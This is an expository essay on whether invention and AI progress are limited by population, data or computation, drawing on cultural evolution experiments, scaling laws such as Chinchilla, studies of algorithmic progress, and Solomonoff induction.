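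He then compared landmasses that rising seas had separated after the last ice age. People on larger landmasses seem to have developed more technology. By 1500, there were about five people per square kilometre in Europe, Asia and Africa, about 0.4 in the Americas and about 0.03 in Australia. Estimates for Tasmania are too rough to rank it against Australia by density, but its people had simpler technology than Australia's. On nearby Flinders Island, which was smaller still, the population had died out.

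Five landmasses are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. For example, people in Europe and Asia had more wild plants and animals that they could domesticate. Kremer's explanation also doesn't require variety or people in different places noticing different things. It works just as well if a larger population only means more brains, so it is consistent with the view that computation limits the pace of invention.

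The same problem arises with cities. Henrich and colleagues cite research in which the logarithm of a city's population strongly predicts its innovation, measured, for example, by patents or the number of inventors. People in a large city meet a greater variety of others, but the city also has more people, lets them specialise more narrowly, and may have attracted inventive people because of its size.

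*Modelling effects of inter-group contact* distinguishes some of the ways in which a larger population could end up with more tools. A large group will invent more tools "simply because they contain more innovators". It is also less likely to lose a tool, because more people know how to make it, and contact between groups lets people combine ideas. Learning from others matters for keeping and combining tools, but the first effect would occur even without it. We can't tell which effect was at work from the numbers of people and tools alone.

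Recent history shows that Kremer's assumption of proportional returns is too optimistic. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) divides the rate of progress in various fields by the research effort behind it. It measures effort as research spending, including equipment as well as salaries, divided by the wages of skilled workers. For the US economy as a whole, effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so progress per unit of effort has fallen by a factor of about 41. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times the effort it took in the early 1970s.

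Extra research can still achieve a lot. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times. That is about five doublings in transistor count for each doubling of effort, which would put r, the returns to research effort in the earlier discussion of AI software, at about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Progress can remain fast while progress per researcher falls steadily, as long as effort keeps growing.

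Bloom and colleagues' figures also fit more than one explanation of why new ideas now take more research effort to find. The easiest ideas may already have been found, so both thinking and observation will yield less than they used to. But modern researchers also read the same journals and follow the same successes, so another thousand of them may add little variety. Laboratory experiments can separate these explanations, but national statistics can't, because people, equipment and communication all increased together.

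### Group size in the laboratory

Derex and Mesoudi describe a 2013 experiment in which participants in groups of two, four, eight and 16 saw demonstrations of how to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. In larger groups, tools were more likely to improve and less likely to get worse. Small groups were also more likely to give up the complex, more rewarding tool and keep only the simple one, as Henrich's model would predict.

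Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that researchers can analyse such data at more than one level, and should draw their conclusions accordingly. A group of 16 might well contain the best net-maker even if its average member is no better than the average member of a pair. Keeping a skill alive depends on the best net-maker, but a larger group also has more chances to produce one.

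In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues varied the number of people each learner could copy. Participants edited images or tied knots, then passed on what they had learned to the next participants. Skills improved more, or decayed less, when learners could choose among five people than when they had only one. Learners could see each person's score, and in the knot-tying experiment they overwhelmingly chose to watch just one of the five. They benefited from being able to pick the best person, not from combining what several people knew. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi had 80 participants solve jigsaw puzzles and also found that larger groups did better.

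An experiment with paper planes had the opposite result. Caldwell and Millen (2010), in *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory*, showed people the planes of one, two or three others, then asked them to build one that would fly as far as possible. The researchers were surprised that seeing more planes gave no advantage. But everyone had the same total time to look, so those who saw three planes had less time for each.

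Fay, De Kleine and colleagues corrected this in a larger experiment with 543 students (*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, 2019). Each student studied the planes of one, two or four people from the previous round before building one. For comparison, other students worked alone and built eight planes each. The table shows how much farther the planes flew in the eighth round than in the first.

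| Planes each student could study | Change in flight distance |
|---|---|
| None by others (worked alone) | +1.38 m |
| One | +1.21 m |
| Two | +0.22 m |
| Four | −0.23 m |

The larger groups met the conditions of the population theory, since their planes varied more and the best plane in their first round flew farther. But students who saw more planes copied less accurately. Fay and colleagues suggest that four designs, each with its own folds and flight distance, were too much to hold in mind at once.

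Derex and Mesoudi object that students had to spend a minute and a half on every plane, including the bad ones, while Henrich's model lets learners choose whom to copy. The objection is fair, but Fay and colleagues wanted to find out whether more people help when learners don't have that choice. Together, the results suggest that extra people help when learners can easily tell who is best and ignore everyone else. In the experiments where extra people helped, learners could see scores. People who want to copy the best doctor or farmer often have no such score, and may have to wait years to see who was right.

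The paper plane experiment also gives some support to the view that computation is the bottleneck. The students with four planes had more data than those with one, but did worse. If Fay and colleagues are right about the reason, these students were limited by their capacity to process the data rather than by a shortage of it.

### Six people connected in two ways

The clearest test of information flow held the number of people fixed. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, had 144 students in Montpellier play a computer game in groups of six. Each player had 72 turns to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. In 12 groups, everyone saw what all five others had just tried. The other 12 groups were split into three pairs, and for the first 36 turns players saw only their partner's attempts. After that, players visited another pair in rotation,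 staying for three turns before returning to their own. Every group therefore made 432 attempts, but the players in pairs saw fewer of them.

The game penalised players for mixing ingredients from two families that they didn't know existed. Each remedy combined three ingredients from a set of six, and players could use the same one more than once, so there were 56 possible remedies. Each family had three ingredients, worth 6, 8 and 10 points. The game added up the three values, multiplied the total by 1, 1.5 or 2 depending on whether the remedy had one, two or three different ingredients, and halved the result if the families were mixed.

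Each of the two families had a best opening remedy that used all three of its ingredients, for a score of (6 + 8 + 10) × 2 = 48. A player who found one of these remedies and then swapped in one ingredient from the other family could score at most 28, so exploring that family further seemed pointless. Finding either remedy unlocked a new ingredient and started a separate path, A or B, which led to two more ingredients. To get beyond the third stage, players had to combine the third ingredient from path A with the third from path B.

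| Groups that reached the third stage | Fully connected (12 groups) | Three pairs (12 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| On path A | 6 | 11 |
| On path B | 4 | 8 |
| On both paths | 0 | 7 |

All seven groups that completed both paths went on to combine them. All seven were groups of pairs, and the chance of that would have been only about 0.2% if the way the players were connected had made no difference.

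The fully connected groups did better at first. When someone discovered a useful ingredient, players who saw it usually adopted it within two turns, so a fully connected group soon followed whichever path one of its members had found first. On average, these groups stopped improving after only 35 turns. The pairs were slower, but they often followed different paths, so the later visits brought in something new. Five groups of pairs failed to complete both paths, three of them because all their pairs had happened to choose the same path.

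Brainpower can't explain this difference, since both kinds of group had the same number of people and the same number of attempts. The groups differed in the variety of things they had tried by the time they shared their results. This result is better evidence for the importance of cultural variance than any comparison of large and small populations. It also counts against the idea that more connection is always better.

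It is less clear how far the result applies outside the game. Derex and Boyd designed the game so that progress required both paths, and players could always look up how to make an ingredient, so they never lost a discovery. Derex and Boyd acknowledge that small isolated groups forget things in real life. They also discuss an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, in which players searched a map for the most valuable spot and could jump to any point on it. Better-connected groups did better in that experiment because one lucky jump could free a group from a poor choice.

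The experiment also doesn't show that variety has to come from different people. A single player who suspected the trap could have tried all 56 opening remedies and deliberately followed both paths, and six players with 432 attempts had more than enough to do so. A computer program could do the same if it were designed to keep exploring options that looked worse, though it would still need the game to score each attempt, as the students did. The experiment therefore supports the claim that invention needs varied trials and feedback, but leaves open whether a population is the only good source of that variety.

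### How much connection is best?

The results of computer models generally match Derex and Boyd's conclusion that a population can be too well connected. In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, accumulated culture grows with the logarithm of population size when everyone is connected. As the number of links per person rises, the average payoff rises and then falls, while the number of different innovations falls throughout. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* reports a similar trade-off, in which better-connected groups become more skilled but know fewer different things. Such models show only what follows from their assumptions, but different assumptions have led to much the same trade-off.

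The best amount of contact in a real society depends on how often people forget, how often they invent and how much they gain by combining ideas, and nobody has good measurements of these. Derex and Mesoudi discuss a simulation based on the real social networks of hunter-gatherers, in which loosely linked camps sped up innovation. However, the simulation left out the loss of skills, so it included a benefit of isolation but not its main drawback. They suggest that the best amount of contact may differ between skills. A craft that takes years to master may need close and repeated contact, while a technique that is easy to copy and judge may develop faster among groups that meet only occasionally.

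## Did AI advance because data grew or because computation grew?

Data and computation grew together for most of AI's history, so either one can look like the cause of its progress. Only a few studies have varied one while holding the other fixed.

### Breakthroughs that followed new data

In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft tested how well programs could use the rest of a sentence to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Researchers usually trained such programs on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill trained them on up to a billion, and the programs kept improving. Even the weakest method with a billion words beat the strongest with a million, so Banko and Brill suggested that researchers consider spending less on algorithms and more on collecting text.

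In a 2009 essay, "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data", Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They thought machine translation and speech recognition had succeeded because people already produced translations and transcripts in large quantities for their own purposes.

The best-known example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published in 2009. In its 2012 contest, programs learned from about 1.2 million photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network called AlexNet. The right answer was among its top five guesses about 85% of the time, compared with 74% for the runner-up. AlexNet's basic design, the convolutional network, dated from the 1980s.

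The computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross tried to generalise from such cases in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016). For six famous results, he compared the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset.

| Result | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Chess (IBM's Deep Blue), 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Arabic and Chinese translation (Google), 2005 | 17 | 0 |
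| The quiz show *Jeopardy!* (IBM's Watson), 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| Recognising objects in photographs (Google), 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| Atari video games (DeepMind), 2015 | 23 | 2 |

At the time of the breakthroughs, the algorithms were on average about 18 years old and the datasets less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that the algorithms behind many breakthroughs had already been published, and that the breakthroughs came once somebody collected the right data.

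Six hand-picked cases can't establish much, and the method favours datasets. Wissner-Gross dated each algorithm from an early ancestor but was less strict in dating the data. He counted Watson's documents as one year old because of an update, although Wikipedia, one of their sources, was ten. The Atari games are not really records, since the program produced its own experience by playing them. He also left out hardware. IBM designed new chess chips for Deep Blue's 1997 match, so a column for the age of the computer might show even shorter delays.

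In 2016, Wissner-Gross guessed that existing algorithms and hardware might already be enough for machines to pass standardised exams within a few years, given the right training data. Language models later passed such exams, but they used the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and far more computation than anyone was using when he wrote.

Jack Morris updated the argument in his 2025 Freethink essay on new datasets. He counts four breakthroughs behind today's language models and matches each with a new source of data. AlexNet used ImageNet, and Transformers used text from the web. In 2022, OpenAI trained a model on people's judgements of which answers were good. The reasoning models of 2024 learned from verifiers, such as calculators and compilers, which check answers automatically. Morris thinks the underlying methods all existed by the 1990s, so he expects the next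 breakthrough to come from new data too, perhaps from video or robots.

Morris's best evidence is a project in which researchers spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a rival to the Transformer. It ended up performing about as well as a Transformer trained on the same data. He infers that there is an upper limit to what any method can learn from a given dataset. Such a limit may well exist, but two designs can also perform equally well because both have too little computation or lack the same idea.

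Morris also suggests that without Transformers, researchers might have settled for an older kind of network, the LSTM. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of both on the same kind of text. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of skill, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extrapolate that the difference would be about 350-fold for the training runs of 2023. They also cite an estimate that training budgets grew about fourfold a year, so researchers who had only LSTMs might have reached the same results about four years later. By these figures, new ideas matter a good deal, although more computation could eventually have made up for the lack of Transformers.

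Morris's fourth source of data, the verifier, differs most from the others because it contains no examples, so the model has to use computation to produce its own.

### Data that had to wait for computers

AlexNet's designers credited both data and computation. They trained the network for five or six days on two video-game graphics processors, and reported that the processors' memory limited its size. They expected both faster processors and larger datasets to improve the results. The contest's history also suggests that photographs alone weren't enough. The winners in 2010 and 2011 had about as many training photographs as AlexNet, but their error rates were about 28% and 26%, compared with about 15% for AlexNet.

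The delay was much longer for text. According to Edge, Google's 2005 translation system drew on more than 1.8 trillion tokens from web and news pages. Fifteen years later, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on only 300 billion tokens. In 2022, DeepMind trained its Chinchilla model on 1.4 trillion, still less than Google had in 2005.

Training Chinchilla would have taken more than 60 years on the fastest supercomputer of 2005, IBM's BlueGene/L. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10^23 operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. BlueGene/L could do about 2.8 × 10^14 operations a second. Google's system could use so much text in 2005 because it did far less computation on it, mainly counting how often short sequences of words occurred.

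Morris's own forecast also gives computation a large role. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and he expects Google to train on it as soon as models are efficient enough or computers are powerful enough. If he is right, the data for the next breakthrough already exists, and the timing depends on computation or better algorithms.

Historical examples can show that AI needed both data and computation to advance, but not how much more of either would have helped at a given time. Researchers use scaling laws to estimate that.

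### The Chinchilla law

Scaling laws predict a model's error, measured as its loss. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over many tokens. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers who had ten times as much compute to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years, developers built models of up to 530 billion parameters and still trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this advice at DeepMind by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarised the results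 in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited data. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

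If the model were infinitely large, the second term would vanish. With 10^12 tokens, the remaining excess error would be 410.7/10^(12 × 0.28), or about 0.18. With 10^13 tokens, it would be about 0.09. Ten times as much text would therefore remove about half of the remaining excess error, which no increase in model size could do, because N does not appear in the third term. Likewise, even unlimited text would not reduce the error from a small model.

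The lowest loss for a given amount of compute therefore comes from increasing model size and data together, each roughly as the square root of compute, with about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind had used about 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train Gopher. At that ratio, the same compute is enough for about 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with roughly those numbers. The table compares the two models, with excess errors calculated by putting their sizes into a later, better-fitting version of the formula.

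| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Excess error from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Excess error from limited data | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| Score on BIG-bench, a varied set of tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in only four. This is the clearest evidence from that period that large models were short of data. The experiment was imperfect because DeepMind also switched to a somewhat better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training.

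Chinchilla's extra text came from the same collection that Gopher learned from, but DeepMind had used less of it for Gopher. The supply of data and compute changed little between the two models. DeepMind had gained a better understanding of how to divide its compute between model size and training text.

The constants in the formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 data points from their position and colour on a chart in the original paper, and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and DeepMind's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at typical dataset sizes. The new estimates are E = 1.82, B = 2,085 and β = 0.37. With these values, going from 10^12 to 10^13 tokens cuts the excess error from 0.085 to 0.037. Data is still a limit, but at these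 sizes it leaves less than half the error that the original constants implied.

The new constants undercut one of the most striking arguments for a data bottleneck. With the original constants, an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have an excess error of 0.251, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 0.247, so no amount of computation could make up for the missing text. With the new constants, the infinite model's excess error would be 0.13, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla. Making a model infinitely large would still be an absurd way to achieve such a small gain, but the claim that it could never catch up depended on a fitting error.

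The advice to increase model size and data together has held up better. The new fit also gives about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the original formula implied about 70, which contradicted how DeepMind had trained Chinchilla. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) again finds that the best model size grows as the square root of compute in a later set of models. But the formula may need changes. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified version that roughly halves the prediction error within the range of one set of models, though it is little better for models far outside that range.

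### Dividing the credit

If developers follow the Chinchilla rule, they use a 100-fold increase in compute to train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. Progress that a study attributes to compute may therefore be partly due to data.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the main study of its kind, fitted a modified Chinchilla law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The modified law lets each parameter and token become more effective every year, to represent better algorithms. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to 14 months. Over nine years, this is a 22,000-fold improvement, while the compute developers used rose about a million-fold.

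Ho and colleagues then used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to estimate each cause's share of the gains. The method adds the causes one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes. They attribute 60–95% of the gains to scale and 5–40% to algorithms. The table breaks down their result for some pairs of models.

| Improvement from | More parameters | More data | Better use of parameters | Better use of data, or better data |
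|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 2012 network to a 2016 LSTM | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
| A 2016 LSTM to a 2018 Transformer | 79.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| A 2012 network to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |

In the bottom row, scale accounts for 81% of the improvement, but the two data columns add up to 49%, about as much as the two for parameters. So the same figures could support a headline about either scale or data. The other rows show how much the answer depends on which two models are compared, with the share credited to more data ranging from nothing to almost half.

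The last column combines gains from algorithms that learn more from each token with gains from datasets that have better tokens. Both have the same effect in this model, and Ho and colleagues say they can't tell them apart. The difference matters for forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study for the view that algorithms mostly help models get more out of their data, so data will not become a bottleneck. But if much of the gain came from better text, AI may depend on a continuing supply of good text.

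Estimates for computer vision are just as wide. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* examines about 100 models that classify ImageNet photographs and reports that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. According to Ho and colleagues, its researchers credited 25–70% of the gains to algorithms, 30–55% to compute and 10–30% to data. Unlike in the language results, most of these algorithms made better use of compute. But all the models came after ImageNet existed, so the study can't measure how much the field gained from having the photographs.

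Some of the progress credited to algorithms may also be due to compute. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer and replaced its improvements with older methods one at a time. Most of the improvements each saved less than half of the compute. The large savings came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers and from the Chinchilla rule, both of which help more as training runs grow. Extrapolated to 2023, these two changes make up 88% of the efficiency gains the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

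Such changes make measured progress depend on which model is used as the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, need about half the compute of an ordinary Transformer at any scale. Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts model every year and changes nothing else. Its efficiency never improves relative to an ordinary Transformer, but appears to improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the models are growing. A forecaster who extrapolated that 63% to a future with a fixed supply of chips would expect progress that could not happen.

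The evidence on this question is thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with fewer than 30 million parameters and extrapolated their LSTM results by a factor of more than 100,000 in compute. They recovered a 3,360-fold gain, 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain Ho and colleagues estimated. They suggest that better data could explain some of the difference, but they didn't test any datasets.

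### Better data counted as better algorithms

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks data explains much more than that. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he points out that forecasters measure the contribution of compute and call everything else "algorithmic". He compares two openly available models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. Their designs and training methods are almost identical, but Qwen3 is much better, which he attributes mostly to its data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge numbers of AI-written mathematics and coding problems.

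Millidge admits that he is arguing from experience in the field and presents no detailed evidence. Qwen3's dataset was also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate quality. By "high quality" he mostly means text that resembles the tasks developers care about, including the tests they use. He compares this to parents obsessively preparing a child for one exam. Some of this progress may therefore be the kind that Reed warned about, in which scores rise faster than ability.

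Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute, which would settle much of this. Patel and Han ran such an experiment a year later, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models on combinations of published training recipes from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2, and public text collections from the same years. They scored each model on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At their largest budget, 10^19 operations, the newest text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold.

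If the savings from new text and the new recipe were independent, together they would come to about 44-fold. Patel and Han report a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years, so the savings evidently overlap. The share attributed to each depends on which is counted first. If both savings are measured from the 2019 models, counting the text first leaves only a further 1.25-fold saving for the recipe. Counting the recipe first still leaves about a fourfold saving for the text. Data accounts for more of the saving in either order, but by a smaller margin when it is counted second.

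The result may not apply to large models. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a great deal, whereas a large one can also learn from mediocre text. The choice of test also matters. The Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the 2019 web pages, probably because the test questions reward knowledge of ordinary English prose. Patel and Han add that better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't show.

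A comparison using a larger model also favours data. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model with 10 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens twice, once with the developers' old mixture of text and once with their new one. The new mixture did better on every group of tests, with the largest gains in mathematics and coding. This is good evidence that the choice of text still matters at this size, but the developers didn't also compare old and new algorithms.

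Most of what Patel and Han call progress in data was progress in selection. Most of their collections are subsets of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The newer ones are better largely because researchers found better ways to filter the archive, for example by training a program to predict which pages would improve a model. Very little of the gain came from new observations of the world, or even from previously unavailable kinds of text. The experiment therefore supports the claim that data matters, but also that clever processing can get much more out of existing records.

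AI might then speed up this work too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, points out that automated researchers could try many filters and see which ones help. That reduces the worry that a software intelligence explosion would stall because past progress credited to software really came from data. But the gains from selecting among a fixed set of pages are limited.

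In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, also writes that he now thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer for what the study measured. His best guess is that, once reasoning and other later training are included, the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year (range twofold to 50-fold). At that rate, GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, should differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million. Their designs do not look different enough to explain that. Ho suspects that better data and methods that work best at large scale are both responsible, though he isn't sure they are enough. He favours data as the explanation for the past year, because models improved without much growth in training compute.

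Some of this better data comes from other models. A small language model called DistilBERT learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT, and kept 97% of its abilities with about 3% of the training compute. If we consider only DistilBERT's own training, those outputs look like unusually good data, but they are also the product of all the computation that went into BERT. As more training text comes from models, it becomes harder to say whether a gain is due to data or to the compute used to train earlier models.

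### Did the text run out?

If large models need more text every year, they should eventually use up what people have written. The first version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast that developers would exhaust the supply of high-quality text before 2026. The current version forecasts that training sets will match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032.

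The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that the largest models could use about 3,000 times more training compute by 2030 if the recent trend continues. Under the Chinchilla rule, training data should grow with the square root of compute, so these models would need about 55 times as much text, and people will not write that much more by then.

Developers have also begun training models on more text than the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on more tokens is cheaper to run. Patel and Han say that the largest companies now exceed the ratio by up to 100-fold. Villalobos and colleagues allowed for this and expected it to bring forward slightly the date when text runs out.

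Developers have responded partly by reusing text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a final training run that repeats some datasets many times, both to reach the planned token count and to train the model more on especially valuable material. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that careful adjustments keep repetition useful for longer, though more unique text still helps. Others generate new text with AI, as in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026).

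AI companies have also bought data that was never on the web, including expert-written examples and reinforcement learning environments. According to Millidge, two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. Patel and Han say that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, which depends less on a supply of text.

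Models have continued to improve since the early date for high-quality text, including on the index that Cunningham and colleagues used, although many people expected a slowdown. But Villalobos and colleagues had not forecast that progress would stop, and named synthetic data and better data efficiency as possible ways to continue. We also can't tell exactly when good text became scarce, because companies rarely publish what they train on, and some would repeat their best material even if they had plenty of other text.

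AI companies pay doctors, programmers and bankers to write examples when they could buy more chips instead, which suggests that computation can't easily replace missing data. But the amount of human text doesn't seem to be a hard limit either, because models haven't stalled as fresh text has become scarce. Companies seem to have found substitutes, but these are expensive, and many still depend on people who know how to do the work.

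## How far can computation replace missing data?

AI companies still pay people to write training examples, but mathematical theory suggests that a machine with unlimited computation would need very little data. The best-known result describes an ideal predictor that nobody could build, but it shows the limit of what more computation could extract from existing data.

### An ideal predictor

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a way to predict the next item in any sequence, such as the next bit of a camera's signal. His method, called Solomonoff induction, considers every computer program that might be producing the sequence. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Programs that predict badly lose weight as data comes in, and the forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

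Let K be the length of the shortest program that describes the true source. At each step, take the difference between the forecast probability that the next bit is 1 and the true probability, and square it. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff published a limit on the sum of these errors 14 years after he proposed the method. For an endless sequence of bits, it is:

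Total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.35K

The true program has a starting weight of 2^(−K) in the average, so the forecast always gives the data at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true program gives it. The natural logarithm of the forecast's probability can therefore be at most K ln 2 below that of the true program's. An error of size d adds at least 2d² to this gap on average, so the squared errors can add up to no more than half of K ln 2. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) states the limit in terms of the source's starting weight, which gives the same formula. The limit in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) is about twice as large because it counts the errors for 0 and for 1 separately.

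Suppose the source needs a program of 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters. The total squared error is then at most 347. A forecast that is off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01, so the predictor can be that far off only about 35,000 times on average, however long it runs. For a source without randomness, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an upper limit on the number of wrong predictions of about 1.4 times the program's length in bits, or 1,400 in this case. By comparison, an uncompressed one-megapixel colour photograph contains 24 million bits.

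In principle, then, computation could replace an enormous amount of data. But the formula limits only the number of errors, not when they happen. A predictor connected to a camera in a dark room would soon make almost no errors, but it still couldn't predict what the room looks like with the light on.

The method is also impossible to carry out. No program can compute K in general, and there are about 3 × 10^150 possible programs of 500 bits, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Someone also has to choose the programming language, which affects which theories are short. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that the method eventually succeeds even with a terrible choice of language. With little data, however, the choice could determine which theory ranks first.

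### Theories that fit the same data

Some questions would defeat even the ideal predictor. Bayes' rule says how evidence should change the odds between theories A and B:

New odds = old odds × (probability of the data under A ÷ probability of the data under B)

If theories A and B predict the same observations, no observation can change the odds between them. If the predictor halves a theory's starting probability for each extra bit in its program, and A's program is ten bits shorter than B's, it will assign A 1,024 times the probability of B. The ratio will be the same after a billion observations. It comes only from A's shorter program, and more computation can't show whether it is right to favor A.

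*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a computer scientist who has done AI research at Google Brain, gives an example. Someone says they have three siblings, and that the first is male and the second is female. No superintelligence could tell from this whether the third is male or female, though it might find out from the person's Facebook photos.

The same essay argues that even when the data contain the answer, finding it can take too long. A map contains everything needed to find the shortest route through a few hundred cities, but checking every route would take longer than the lifetime of the universe, even on computers millions of times faster than ours. The author admits that this doesn't prove anything about discovering physical laws, since nobody knows how many steps that takes. Cleverer methods can solve many large route problems without checking every route. Still, the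 example shows that having enough data doesn't guarantee a practical way to use it.

### Three frames of a falling apple

In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky made a famous claim about how much a mind could learn from very little data. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries about 4.2 million bits over a month and a half. Scientists work out that the pattern may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and after several more messages they understand much of the physics of the universe that sent it. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He adds that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity "as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's mechanics.

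Yudkowsky accepts that there is a theoretical limit on what can be inferred from data, because one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. He thinks this limit is far beyond anything people achieve. He has a good case if we only count bits. According to one of his readers, Yudkowsky puts the complexity of the laws of physics at about 500 bits, and a single video frame contains millions. But very few of those bits have anything to do with gravity.

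For an apple falling one metre, general relativity corrects Newton's prediction by a fraction of roughly gh/c², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, h is the height and c is the speed of light. This comes to 9.8 × 1 ÷ (9 × 10^16), or about 10^−16, so the two predictions of the apple's position differ by about a tenth of the width of a proton. A camera with 1,000 pixels along that metre resolves about a millimetre, so it would have to be about ten trillion times sharper to detect the difference.

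Three frames are also very few. At 30 frames a second, an apple that starts from rest falls only about two centimetres between the first frame and the third. Three positions give one estimate of its acceleration and no way to check whether the acceleration is constant.

The most detailed reply, a computational physicist's essay titled *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), argues that the video wouldn't even favour Newton's law that masses attract each other. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To explain the fall by attraction, the machine would have to assume an unseen object some 10^25 times heavier than anything in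 the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the 1790s with a heavy ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind. The physicist argues that nobody makes such a measurement by accident. Similarly, the evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity over Newton's came from a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and from starlight bending near the Sun during an eclipse. The essay also invites readers to study pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made without either theory.

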